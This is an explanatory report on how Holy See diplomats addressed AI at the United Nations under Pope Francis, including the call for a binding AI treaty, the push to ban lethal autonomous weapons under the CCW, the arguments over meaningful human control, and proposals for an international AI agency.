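# Holy See statements on AI governance at the United Nations under Pope Francis, 2013–2025

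## How does the Holy See take part in the UN, and what did Pope Francis ask for on AI?

During the papacy of Francis, from 13 March 2013 to 21 April 2025, Holy See diplomats spoke repeatedly at the United Nations about artificial intelligence. They began in Geneva with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Later they addressed AI in general, in both Geneva and New York. Francis himself asked governments for a binding international treaty on AI in December 2023, and in June 2024 he asked the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, to ban the use of autonomous weapons. The Holy See's legal standing differs from one UN forum to another, which partly determined what his diplomats could do with those requests.

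### An observer in New York

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. It consists of the pope, the Secretariat of State and the other departments that help him govern. According to the Holy See Mission, its office at the UN in New York, the Holy See's sovereignty attaches to the person of the pope and not to a territory. The Holy See can make treaties as the legal equal of a state, and it sends and receives ambassadors. Vatican City State is a separate legal person, a small territory in Rome created by the 1929 Lateran Treaty between Italy and the Holy See. The Holy See is much older. It held no territory from 1870 to 1929, but other governments still recognised it, as a speaker noted in a text published by Fordham Now.

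The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 6 April 1964. The General Assembly set out its rights in resolution 58/314 of 1 July 2004, which the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces in full. The Holy See may speak in the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders and ministers, and on any agenda item in plenary, after the last member state on the list. It may also reply to other speakers and circulate its papers as official documents without going through a member state. It may not vote or put forward candidates.

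The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* explains how the resolution works in practice, including some of the limits on the Holy See's participation. The Holy See cannot move to adjourn or close a debate. It can co-sponsor a draft resolution only if the draft mentions the Holy See, and never as the sole sponsor. A draft on AI would not ordinarily mention it, so the delegation usually could not co-sponsor one. It also cannot vote, but it can argue its position in debate and lobby other delegations informally.

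The Holy See does, however, vote at conferences the Assembly convenes for "all States" (UN members plus the members of UN specialised agencies), where it sits in alphabetical order among the others. If governments ever negotiated the AI treaty Francis asked for at such a conference, the Holy See would have a full vote on it.

Some people think the Holy See should not have a state's seat at the UN. When the question of membership first came up, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought it undesirable because so tiny a state could not carry out a member's duties. CNEWA, a Catholic aid agency, notes that he was confusing the Holy See with the Vatican. *The "See Change" Campaign*, by Catholics for Choice, argues that the arrangement is unfair because no other religion has a state's privileges at the UN, and that the Catholic Church should take part as a non-governmental organisation. The Holy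 See would lose a good deal from that change in talks on autonomous weapons, where it has more than an observer's rights.

### A full party in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, so a new rule on autonomous weapons could take the form of another protocol. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* shows that the Holy See acceded on 22 July 1997 and accepted the first three protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the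 Holy See among 128 parties as of March 2025.

The declaration the Holy See made on joining the CCW anticipates its later position on AI. The Holy See called the convention an important instrument but said that the changes made so far to the mines protocol were "insufficient and inadequate". It said it was joining to support every effort towards a total ban on anti-personnel mines. States agreed such a ban later that year in a separate treaty outside the CCW. The Holy See still defends that treaty. In 2025, its Geneva observer appealed to more states to join and voiced concern that some parties intended to leave (Independent Catholic News, 2025).

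In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to hold talks on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties moved the work to a Group of Governmental Experts. The Holy See is a party to the CCW, so it takes part in this work with the same status as the United States or Russia.

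The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2021) described how a few countries did so at the December 2021 review conference, on autonomous weapons and on incendiary weapons. In principle the Holy See has the same power, but a veto is most useful to a government that is content with existing law, and the Holy See wants new law. If it blocked a text it found too weak, it would probably be left with no text at all. The expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains a working description of an autonomous weapon and other agreed wording, but all of it is provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

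Party status at least secures the Holy See's right to take part in CCW meetings. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if observers' participation was restricted, so the parties had to meet informally instead. Such restrictions can affect campaign groups but not the Holy See, because it is a party. This is a practical argument against giving it the status that Catholics for Choice proposes.

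### Who speaks

The two most influential officials are in Rome. Cardinal Pietro Parolin is Secretary of State, the pope's chief minister, and Archbishop Paul Gallagher is in effect the foreign minister. Both have addressed the General Assembly on AI. The permanent observers do the routine work. In New York, Archbishop Bernardito Auza held the post, followed by Archbishop Gabriele Caccia. In Geneva, where the CCW meets, Archbishops Silvano Tomasi, Ivan Jurkovič, Fortunatus Nwachukwu and Ettore Balestrero held it in turn. After Francis's death, Pope Leo XIV moved Caccia to Washington in March 2026 and on 25 July named the Lebanese archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis to succeed him in New York, according to Kathpress' *Papst macht Libanesen zum Vatikan-Vertreter bei der UNO*.

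The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, is an exception because Vatican City State takes part as the member, rather than the Holy See, which is a separate legal person. Vatican City State joined the ITU's predecessor soon after 1929, according to the National Catholic Register, and sends its own delegation. Sister Raffaella Petrini, Secretary General of the office that runs the territory, led the delegation at an ITU symposium in New Delhi on 14 October 2024. Her speech took the same position on AI as the Holy See. She recalled its proposal for an international agency on AI, and the text in Vatican City State's *Vatican Delegation at the ITU Global Standard Symposium (GSS-24)* (2024) cites both of Francis's main texts on AI in footnotes.

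### The request for a treaty

The pope publishes a message each year for the World Day of Peace, 1 January. Francis (2023) used the 2024 message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (signed on 8 December 2023), to urge nations to work together on a "binding international treaty" to govern the development and use of AI "in its many forms". The request is in the last of the message's eight sections, which covers international law.

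The reason he gave at the time was AI's global scale. States have a responsibility to regulate AI at home, but international organisations can play a decisive role in reaching agreements among many states and coordinating their application and enforcement. Taken alone, this is a fairly weak argument for a *binding* treaty, since voluntary international guidelines would also address a problem of scale.

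The stronger support comes earlier in the message, where Francis argued that research and technology are never neutral. An AI system's effect depends on its design, the aims of its owners and developers, and where people use it, so nobody can assume in advance that AI will do good. He also argued that it is not enough to presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically, and that bodies must exist to examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of users and everyone else the systems affect. He warned that automated decisions can hide who is responsible and let producers escape their obligations. If that is right, self-regulation fails for a structural reason, and enforceable obligations seem necessary.

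On content he was brief. The treaty should prevent harmful practices, and it should also encourage best practices, by stimulating new and creative approaches and supporting the initiatives of individuals and groups. He attached no list of prohibitions to this passage, but the earlier sections supply plenty of candidates:

- disinformation, including plausible falsehoods from text generators, and interference in elections;
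- surveillance and social credit systems that rank citizens;
- automated judgments on mortgages, jobs, asylum, social assistance or the likelihood that a convicted person will reoffend, where one systematic error can spread into wider inequality;
- manipulation of people's choices through the way a system presents options;
- job losses that enrich a few and impoverish many.

Francis came closest to drafting a rule when he said that producers, deployers and government authorities should all bear clear legal responsibility for manipulation. He also wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in debates about regulation, since global decision-makers often leave them out.

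Francis did not name a forum or a deadline for the treaty, or say which international organisation should supervise it. His phrase "in its many forms" is broad enough to include military AI, but his section on weapons does not ask for a ban or a pause. He wrote there that remote control has already made war colder and more detached. He argued that a weapon system can never be a morally responsible subject, because moral judgment is more than a collection of algorithms, and concluded that human oversight of weapons is imperative.

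### The request for a ban

Francis went further six months later, on 14 June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, as White (2024) reported. The prepared text is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). In it, Francis bases his case against autonomous weapons on a distinction between choosing and deciding.

Francis began by describing AI as an unusual tool. Unlike a knife, which stays under the control of the person holding it, an AI system can adapt to its task and, if its designers intend it to, make choices independently of any person. It makes these technical choices by fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings can not only choose but also decide, which takes practical evaluation and practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek philosophy). He argued that decisions about people's lives must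 therefore stay with people, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over what AI programs choose. Applying this to war, he said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and called on governments to urgently reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use".

The wording is a little narrower than the headline. The ban covers only the use of these weapons, while their development is to be reconsidered, and "ultimately" puts the ban at the end of a process that starts with "ever greater and proper human control". The argument also has a gap. A commander who activates such a weapon also makes a decision, and a defender of these weapons could claim that the machine only makes technical choices within it. Answering that claim requires saying how much control over each attack is enough, which the word "proper"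 does not specify.

Francis did not repeat his request for a treaty, although he was speaking to the heads of some of the governments best placed to start negotiations. This is somewhat surprising, as at least six footnotes in the prepared text refer to the December message. He praised the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of shared principles that organisations began signing in 2020. He also called for "healthy politics" to create the conditions for good use of AI, but left his listeners to decide what form that politics should take.

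### The diplomats came first

Holy See diplomats took a position on autonomous weapons at the UN before Francis's message of December 2023. Its delegates in Geneva had been raising the issue since 2013. In September 2023, more than two months before Francis signed the message, Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, told the General Assembly that talks should begin at once on a legally binding agreement, with a moratorium until they finished. According to CathNews NZ's report of the speech, he also advocated an international organisation for AI. The December message was milder on weapons than Gallagher's speech.

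Gallagher said in that speech that it was imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". The same phrase appears in Francis's message without quotation marks. On 3 April 2024, a Holy See delegate used it again at the UN Disarmament Commission in New York, in quotation marks and with a footnote citing the pope. The most likely explanation is that the same officials worked on all three texts, though this is not stated in any of them.

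That April speech, which the Holy See Mission published as *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), is a good example of the method. It is only a few paragraphs long, and all eight of its footnotes cite Francis, five of them the World Day of Peace message. The delegate said that autonomous weapons cannot be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), but cited no provision of that law. Papal texts have authority inside the Church, and quoting them shows other governments that the position comes from the Pope. But they give delegates from non-Catholic countries no independent reason to agree, so the argument has to persuade those delegates on its merits.

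The delegate only hinted at the request for a treaty. Drawing on the message's case for regulation, he spoke of states cooperating with international organisations to regulate new technologies "in a preventative manner", but did not use the words "binding" or "treaty". Parolin was more direct in the general debate on 28 September 2024, days after the UN's Summit of the Future. In the Holy See Mission's *Leaving no one behind* (2024), he quotes the G7 passage on banning autonomous weapons, then calls for negotiations on a binding ethical and regulatory framework for both military and non-military uses of new technologies, and for a moratorium on the use of autonomous weapons in the meantime.

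## What did the Holy See say about autonomous weapons, and why?

### From drones to a ban, 2013–2016

The Holy See began by supporting a mandate "to start thinking about these important and urgent matters" on 14 November 2013, when the CCW's parties were deciding whether to hold talks on autonomous weapons. Most of the speech by its Geneva observer, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (Tomasi, 2013), was about remotely piloted drones. Tomasi asked who bears responsibility for an unlawful strike when the pilot is thousands of miles away, and whether low risk to one side makes war more attractive. He also warned that drones were spreading quickly. The Holy See later raised all three concerns in its case against autonomous weapons.

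Six months later, at the first expert meeting, Tomasi asked whether machines programmed to comply with international humanitarian law could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, and replied, "The answer is no" (full text in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*, 2014). He wanted meaningful human intervention in every such decision. He did not ask for a ban, though he cited the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons as an example of states acting before a weapon spreads. That November the Holy See (2014) urged the parties to reflect more deeply and "eventually" decide on the necessary measures, and warned against treating the subject from a purely military viewpoint.

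In its ethics paper of 16 April 2015, the mission went much further, writing that completely autonomous armed robots have to be "per se definitively prohibited" because they could escape the limits set by both inventor and user. It ended the paper more tentatively, writing that the risks are serious enough that "we can envisage asking for their prohibition". The paper is one of four Holy See documents in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, which the mission's staff helped to edit.

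On 11 April 2016 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič presented a working paper titled *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and called on the CCW to make a "courageous decision" to prohibit them. He wanted to stop both their development and their use. He argued for acting early because states had mostly regulated chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines only after grave human tragedies. The mission already thought a ban was right in 2015, so the change in 2016 was mainly diplomatic, in that it now asked the body that could adopt a ban to do so.

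### Negotiations and a moratorium, 2018–2025

The CCW did not take that decision. Glatz's *Vatican official* reports that Jurkovič made almost the same appeal in November 2018, after five years of discussion. By the review conference of December 2021, the Holy See was openly disappointed. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* reports that Monsignor John Putzer, then chargé d'affaires of the Geneva mission, repeated its call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and for a moratorium on development and use until they finished. The Holy See also submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which UNODA lists as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. The conference gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts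 on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*, but no mandate to negotiate.

The Holy See also made its case in New York in October 2023, before the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. In its *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee*, the Holy See called giving machines the capacity to kill autonomously "morally abhorrent" and welcomed the Secretary-General's recommendation of a treaty by 2026.

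The Holy See made its most forceful request in Geneva on 26 August 2024, when Balestrero (2024) told the expert group that it was "of the utmost urgency" to produce a "solid legally binding instrument". He also asked for an immediate moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons. He quoted Francis's June G7 address and said battlefields were becoming testing grounds for increasingly sophisticated weapons. The Holy See Mission had been milder that April, when it asked the Disarmament Commission's delegates to keep human dignity central to their discussions.

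The Holy See was less consistent about what states should stop doing in the meantime. Balestrero called for a moratorium on development and use. A month later, in the General Assembly, Parolin called for one on use. In October, in a First Committee statement on conventional weapons, the Holy See urged states to refrain from developing autonomous weapons and did not mention use. These may only be differences in drafting, but a government that wanted to comply would need to know which version applied. A pause on development, unlike one on use, would stop laboratory work that is hard to verify from outside.

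On 22 May 2025, a month after Francis's death, the Holy See (2025) continued to make the request, saying in New York that it "strongly supports" a binding prohibition.

### Why a machine should not make the decision

The Holy See's arguments changed much less than its requests. Its most frequent argument was that a machine cannot be morally responsible. In March 2024, Balestrero said that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot truly think, feel, decide or be held accountable (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*).

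This point alone does not rule out autonomous weapons, because a rifle is not a responsible subject either, and nobody concludes that soldiers may not carry one. The argument also requires the premise that an autonomous weapon takes over something only a responsible subject should do. In August, Balestrero drew that premise from Francis's G7 distinction between choosing and deciding. He quoted Francis's point that an ethical decision takes into account the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the outcome. On this view, an autonomous weapon replaces the soldier's decision with a technical choice, which a rifle does not do.

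In its 2015 paper, the mission argued that autonomous weapons lack prudence in the sense used by Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Prudence is the virtue of applying universal knowledge to particular situations, and people acquire it through experience. To apply a rule, someone has to work out both what the rule is for and which features of the people and the situation matter to it. The mission compared this to the work of a judge, who has to classify facts, fill gaps, settle conflicts between norms and give meaning to vague terms. It added that a sound decision sometimes breaks the letter of a rule to save its spirit.

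Suppose an army seals off a street in a besieged town and orders its sentries to fire on any armed man who crosses after curfew. A man in enemy uniform comes out of a burning apartment block with a rifle on his back and a child in his arms. He leaves the child at an aid post across the street and turns back towards the fire. He has not surrendered, he is not wounded, and no civilian is now close enough to be hurt, so international humanitarian law permits the sentry to shoot him, and the order requires it. A prudent sentry sees that the man is going back for someone else. He knows that the order exists to protect his unit from attack and that nobody is attacking, so he holds his fire, serving the order's purpose even though he disobeys it.

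The mission's argument implies that programmers could never list every exception. A machine instructed to spare anyone carrying out a rescue might next encounter a man using a child as a shield, or one pretending to rescue people so that he can move ammunition. "How could we programme systems that should transgress their own rules?" the mission asked in 2015. It added in 2016 that a machine able to reprogram itself would still be following rules.

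This step of the argument has weakened the most over time. A system that learns from examples does not need a written list of exceptions, and AI systems now interpret loosely worded instructions far better than they did in 2015. The mission did consider learning systems, but objected that nobody could set the criteria by which such a system should pick out past situations as relevant precedents. That is a real difficulty, but it is a technical one that engineers may overcome.

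In the case of the sentry, compassion supports a moral objection but not a legal one. Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the law does not oblige even a human soldier to spare a legitimate target, so it would have been lawful for a machine to shoot the rescuer. The mission has a stronger legal argument on proportionality, the duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. In the 2016 paper, it granted for the sake of argument that a machine might tell combatants from civilians, but denied that a machine could do this weighing, which involves concepts nobody can quantify.

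### Blame, war and proliferation

The other main arguments concern what people would do once they had such weapons. One is that commanders and governments could easily deny responsibility. In 2014 Tomasi claimed that autonomous weapons create an "accountability vacuum" in which it is impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable. The mission was more careful in its 2015 paper. It said that final responsibility still lies with the authority that put the weapon into action, and quoted a Latin legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. In practice, though, that authority could always blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications. The mission feared that this impunity would become a reason to use the weapons, including for targeted killings. In 2016 it added that leaders who could blame a malfunction might take less care to avoid civilian deaths.

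The 2015 version is the better argument because it does not depend on responsibility having vanished. It also allows for a remedy short of a ban, since states could agree that whoever orders the use of an autonomous weapon is responsible for everything it does, including malfunctions. That rule would remove much of the excuse, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent for many war crimes, and the mission doubted that anyone could find intent in a machine's selection of a target.

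Tomasi also argued in 2014 that autonomous weapons make war too easy, because a government that expects "no casualties or tales of horror" on its own side faces less political risk in fighting and loses a reason to hesitate. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, both from the mission, argued against the hope that robots could fight robots and nobody would die. In the opening editorial of the foundation's volume, they wrote that each side in a war looks for the other's weak point, which is always human life, especially civilian life, so an enemy who could not hurt soldiers would attack the population.

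That seems plausible, but it applies equally to piloted drones, cruise missiles and any other way of fighting from a distance. Tomasi had made the point about drones in 2013. In Mauri's view, arguments about the resort to war don't address the central problem, which is whether a machine may apply force to a particular person.

Tomasi accepted that small states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons themselves, but said that once larger states had done so, others could copy them without extreme difficulty. Military inventions "from crossbows to drones", he said, had given their inventors only a temporary advantage. This was his answer to the familiar argument that if we do not build a weapon, someone else will, since they may well be copying ours. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference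 of England and Wales, reports that by 2023 Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu was saying the weapons were already spreading. It also cites a UN report on Libya, which described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator.

This argument is in some tension with another passage of the 2015 paper, where the mission observed that civilian robotics often develops ahead of military robotics and that criminals could arm cheap civilian machines. If the technology comes largely from the civilian economy, a treaty that restrains armies will slow its spread less than Tomasi suggested. Such a treaty could still keep the most capable weapons from being built and copied.

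### "Adequate, meaningful and consistent"

None of these arguments establishes how much human involvement is enough. Putzer's answer in December 2021 was "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision". His general reason was that only humans can see the results of their actions and understand the connection between cause and effect. According to Zengarini's report of the speech, Putzer then explained each word.

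*Adequate* supervision means supervision that can preserve ethical principles and ensure compliance with international humanitarian law. This definition sets a goal but doesn't say how to reach it. Two governments could agree that supervision must be adequate and still disagree about whether one operator can adequately supervise fifty drones.

*Meaningful* supervision implies that the human person always remains the reference point for research, development and use, even where no specific rule exists. Putzer tied this to the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience" in cases the treaties do not cover. On this reading, a government could not defend an autonomous weapon simply by saying that no treaty forbids it. The requirement also applies during research and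 development, long before anyone launches an attack.

*Consistent* supervision means that the system could at no time contradict what the human authority prescribed as the main purpose or result of its intervention. This part is the most useful to an engineer. It excludes any weapon that can revise its own objectives, even one that has never done so, because the test is what the system can do at any time while it operates.

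The mission had offered something more practical in the 2016 working paper. There it described control over a robot as significant under three conditions:

- a human can switch off the autonomous mode at any time;
- people know exactly the area in which the robot operates, what and who is in it, and what may happen there;
- people know all the robot's possible behaviours.

A mine-clearing robot in a fenced area could meet these conditions. An armed drone searching a city for targets would fail the second, however good its software. Mauri adds that a weapon fails if it works too fast for its supervisor to react, because the supervisor then has no real power to call off an attack. The conditions are demanding, perhaps too demanding, because commanders seldom know everything that may happen in a battle, even with only conventional weapons. But a military lawyer could apply them, and would probably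 find the 2021 wording harder to apply.

In 2024 the Holy See's delegates used different standards for human control. Balestrero welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the expert group's draft but asked for more clarity about both. He also supported sorting weapons by whether they are wholly or partly incompatible with existing law, so that states could prohibit some and restrict others. Two months later, the Holy See wanted autonomous weapons "controlled solely by humans" in its general statement to the First Committee. Read literally, that is stricter than supervision and would leave little autonomy to regulate.

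### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, exhaustion and a desire for revenge, which machines don't feel. If an autonomous weapon followed international humanitarian law more reliably than the soldiers it replaced, banning it would leave civilians worse off.

The mission raised this objection itself in 2015. It replied that an officer or soldier who is seriously trained in the law and sensitive to human values can be essential in reducing the barbarity of war. It argued that human presence leaves openings for dialogue, mercy and reconciliation that armed machines "without faces" close off. The mission compared such machines to psychopaths because they are insensitive to signs of suffering, and said that even a machine programmed to detect emotion and imitate empathy would not share another person's burden.

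The reply is weaker than it could have been because it compares a machine with a soldier at his best, while the objection is about soldiers at their worst. The mission called its claim "demonstrable" but did not demonstrate it. In 2014 Tomasi had referred to studies showing that people are innately averse to killing, which gives the claim some support, although he conceded that humans apply compassion imperfectly in the heat of war. A stronger reply would have been that many atrocities have been ordered, and that a machine, though it would never massacre a village out of revenge, would carry out an order to do so.

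The United States approached the question from the side of evidence. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group's April meeting, sets out five ways in which such technologies could reduce harm to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves;
- software that helps commanders notice civilians;
- better estimates of an attack's effects;
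- automated identification, tracking and engagement of targets;
- less need to return fire at once in self-defence.

The last point is closest to the argument about fear. Troops under attack have little time for precautions, but a robot sent ahead of them can wait.

Some of the examples are persuasive. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

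Yet most of the examples do not involve what the Holy See wanted to prohibit. A person chose the bridge as a target. Software that sorts surveillance video informs a commander who still decides, and the automated guns that the paper cites for base defence shoot at incoming rockets and mortar shells. In 2014 Tomasi was concerned with systems that engage human targets. The closest cases are munitions that search for and classify targets after release, such as the Small Diameter Bomb II, then under development. The paper describes their features and expected benefits but does not compare civilian casualties with and without a human selecting the target. The United States showed that precision protects civilians, but not that removing the human from the selection of human targets protects them further.

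### If the machines performed perfectly

Better engineering would answer some of the Holy See's arguments. Mauri calls this kind of argument the "technological objection" and notes that it is inevitably temporary. Examples include the claim that machines cannot apply the law and the mission's August 2021 warnings about swarms of small "kamikaze" drones. According to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021), the mission feared that drones trained on limited data would pick the wrong targets in cities, and that the randomness of a swarm would make its effects indiscriminate. Hacking and unpredictable behaviour are similar problems. The argument about denying responsibility would also lose some force, since nobody could blame a malfunction if the weapon never malfunctioned.

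Better engineering would strengthen two of the other arguments. A government is more tempted to go to war with a cheap, reliable weapon that spares its own soldiers than with an unreliable one, and its rivals have more reason to copy the reliable weapon. These arguments rest on predictions about politics, so evidence could refute them, but improvements in accuracy would not.

The Holy See's objection to a machine deciding that a person should die does not depend on how well the machine performs. Tomasi said in 2014 that programming a weapon to comply with the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient". Mauri imagines a machine that kills an enemy combatant in compliance with every rule, with no dispute about who is accountable, and finds that the Holy See would still object. Others outside the Church share the intuition. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog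 of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the issue as "a moral line" and objects that the human who authorises the attack never has to face the killing.

Mauri thinks the Martens Clause could give this moral objection legal force. The Holy See moved in that direction in October 2024, when it told the First Committee that autonomous weapons "violate public conscience". But it is hard to establish what the public conscience requires. Balestrero pointed to a conference in Vienna in April 2024 and others like it, and in 2021 the mission had mentioned employees who refuse to work on military AI. These examples are evidence of concern among people who follow the subject, but a government that favours these weapons could reasonably ask for more evidence.

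If a perfect machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to use it on moral grounds would also mean more civilian deaths. Neither Tomasi's 2014 statement nor the 2015 paper explains why that would be worth accepting. The mission came closest in 2015, when it wrote that a weapon could satisfy every legal rule and still traumatise a population living permanently beneath machines able to pick out a target at any moment. It conceded that this harm is difficult to quantify.

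## What did it ask for on AI beyond weapons?

The Holy See asked for less on AI in general than it did in the weapons talks. The table lists eight statements on AI in general from the last 19 months of Francis's papacy. Gallagher spoke before Francis asked for a binding treaty, and the other seven statements came after. Only Parolin, on 28 September 2024, asked for binding rules on civilian AI, and no speaker used the word "treaty" for such rules.

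| Date | Speaker and forum | Request on AI in general | New AI organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Sept 2023 | Gallagher, General Assembly | Ethical reflection, and dialogue on the Global Digital Compact | Yes |
| 21 Feb 2024 | Caccia, side event in New York | "Effective regulations" | No |
| 28 May 2024 | Petrini, WSIS+20 forum in Geneva | A governance framework drawn up by experts | Yes |
| 23 Sept 2024 | Parolin, Summit of the Future | A "regulatory framework for AI ethics" | No |
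| 28 Sept 2024 | Parolin, General Assembly | A binding framework for civilian and military uses | No |
| 14 Oct 2024 | Petrini, ITU symposium in New Delhi | Shared policies on safety and ethics | Yes |
| 21–22 Oct 2024 | Balestrero, UN science commission in Geneva | An ethical framework to underpin an international instrument | No |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Balestrero, UN science commission in Geneva | "Ethical regulatory frameworks" | No |

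In September 2024, UN member states annexed the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI, to the Pact for the Future.

### A new international organisation

The Holy See's most concrete proposal, a new international organisation for AI, came out of the weapons debate. Putzer made it at the CCW review conference in December 2021. Zengarini reports that he wanted the organisation to promote "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses", with all states having the right to take part.

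That is very close to Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives its parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they keep their access to civilian technology. If Putzer had this model in mind, it would explain why the idea came up in a debate on weapons. He was asking governments to halt autonomous weapons, and many of them would want assurance that they would not lose civilian AI.

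Gallagher took the proposal to the General Assembly on 26 September 2023. In the Holy See's *Statement at the General Debate of the High-Level Week* (2023), it comes right after the passage on autonomous weapons. Like Putzer, he wanted the exchange of information to serve peaceful uses and the common good. He left out the right of all states to take part and added the aim of integral human development, the Catholic term for the development of the whole person and every person. He also quoted Francis's view that nobody should entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, and said this was valid "in all situations", including weapons.

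Some member states had already called for a new UN entity to help govern AI. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed those calls at the Security Council in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the entity could gather expertise and support joint research on AI tools for development. Gallagher said only that the Holy See "supports the establishment" of an organisation, which does not sound like a claim to have proposed one. The Associated Press, in Newsday's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023), reported that the Vatican "likes the idea".

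The proposal also fit poorly with what Gallagher had just told the Assembly, that UN reform should not start with "the multiplication of meetings, speeches, structures or institutions" but with making existing ones more efficient. He did not explain why AI deserved an exception, though he could have argued that no existing body worked mainly on AI.

Petrini described the organisation differently on 28 May 2024 at the WSIS+20 forum, which reviewed progress since the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005. In Vatican City State's *May Artificial Intelligence continue to develop* (2024), she calls it an "International Agency on Artificial Intelligence" that would "develop a normative and operational framework" for peaceful uses of AI. A footnote traces the proposal to paragraph 24 of the Holy See's working paper for the 2021 review conference. That paper's title, as listed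 by UNODA, also contains the phrase "normative and operational framework", but there the phrase refers to autonomous weapons.

Petrini presented the agency as the one proposed in 2021, although a body that writes rules is very different from one that circulates research. She described the agency in the same words when the organisers of the New Delhi symposium asked what advice she would give other leaders.

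None of these speakers said whether the organisation's norms would be binding, whether it could inspect laboratories or test models, who would fund it, or whether companies could join. Inspection is the most serious omission if the nuclear treaty is the model. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, which makes it safer to share the technology. Much civilian AI also has military uses, and the Holy See's mission had warned in 2015 that criminals could arm cheap civilian machines. An organisation that promoted the fullest possible exchange without inspection might speed up the proliferation that Tomasi had warned about.

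Sharing knowledge about the most capable AI systems would also be difficult in practice, because private companies hold much of it and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. An organisation of states could share only what its members had, unless they first passed laws requiring companies to disclose more.

### Regulation without a treaty

On 21 February 2024, less than three months after Francis signed the message, Caccia hosted an event on AI at UN headquarters with two organisations, Net One and New Humanity. Nobody else had set the agenda, so he had a good opportunity to promote the pope's treaty. In the Holy See's *AI* (2024), he summarises the message, including its warnings about surveillance, discrimination and warfare, but leaves out the treaty. He asks for "effective regulations" without saying who should adopt them.

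Caccia also listed steps that governments and international bodies had already taken, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit, and the European Union's AI Act. All of these are voluntary except the AI Act, which applies to a single region, but Caccia cited the list as evidence that policymakers had recognised the problem rather than as an argument for a treaty. He noted that "in these very days" delegations were working on the Global Digital Compact.

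The Holy See took part in that work. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) covers a round of informal consultations on 29 February, in a summary that an AI system generated from the recording. According to the summary, the Holy See's delegate spoke for less than two and a half minutes and made several requests:

- affordable internet access for everyone, with attention to rural areas and to both young and old people;
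- digital education that supplements human contact, especially in families, and does not replace it;
- strong policies against disinformation, and protection for freedom of expression;
- a separate section of the Compact on protecting children from sexual exploitation, pornography, cyberbullying and addiction.

On AI, the summary records only a general appeal from the Holy See for the ethical use of emerging technologies. This may be partly because the diplomats chairing the talks had put the AI chapter on hold while other UN discussions continued, but China, Japan and Costa Rica still raised AI at the same meeting. The Holy See may have said more, since an automatic summary can miss things and the consultations had other rounds.

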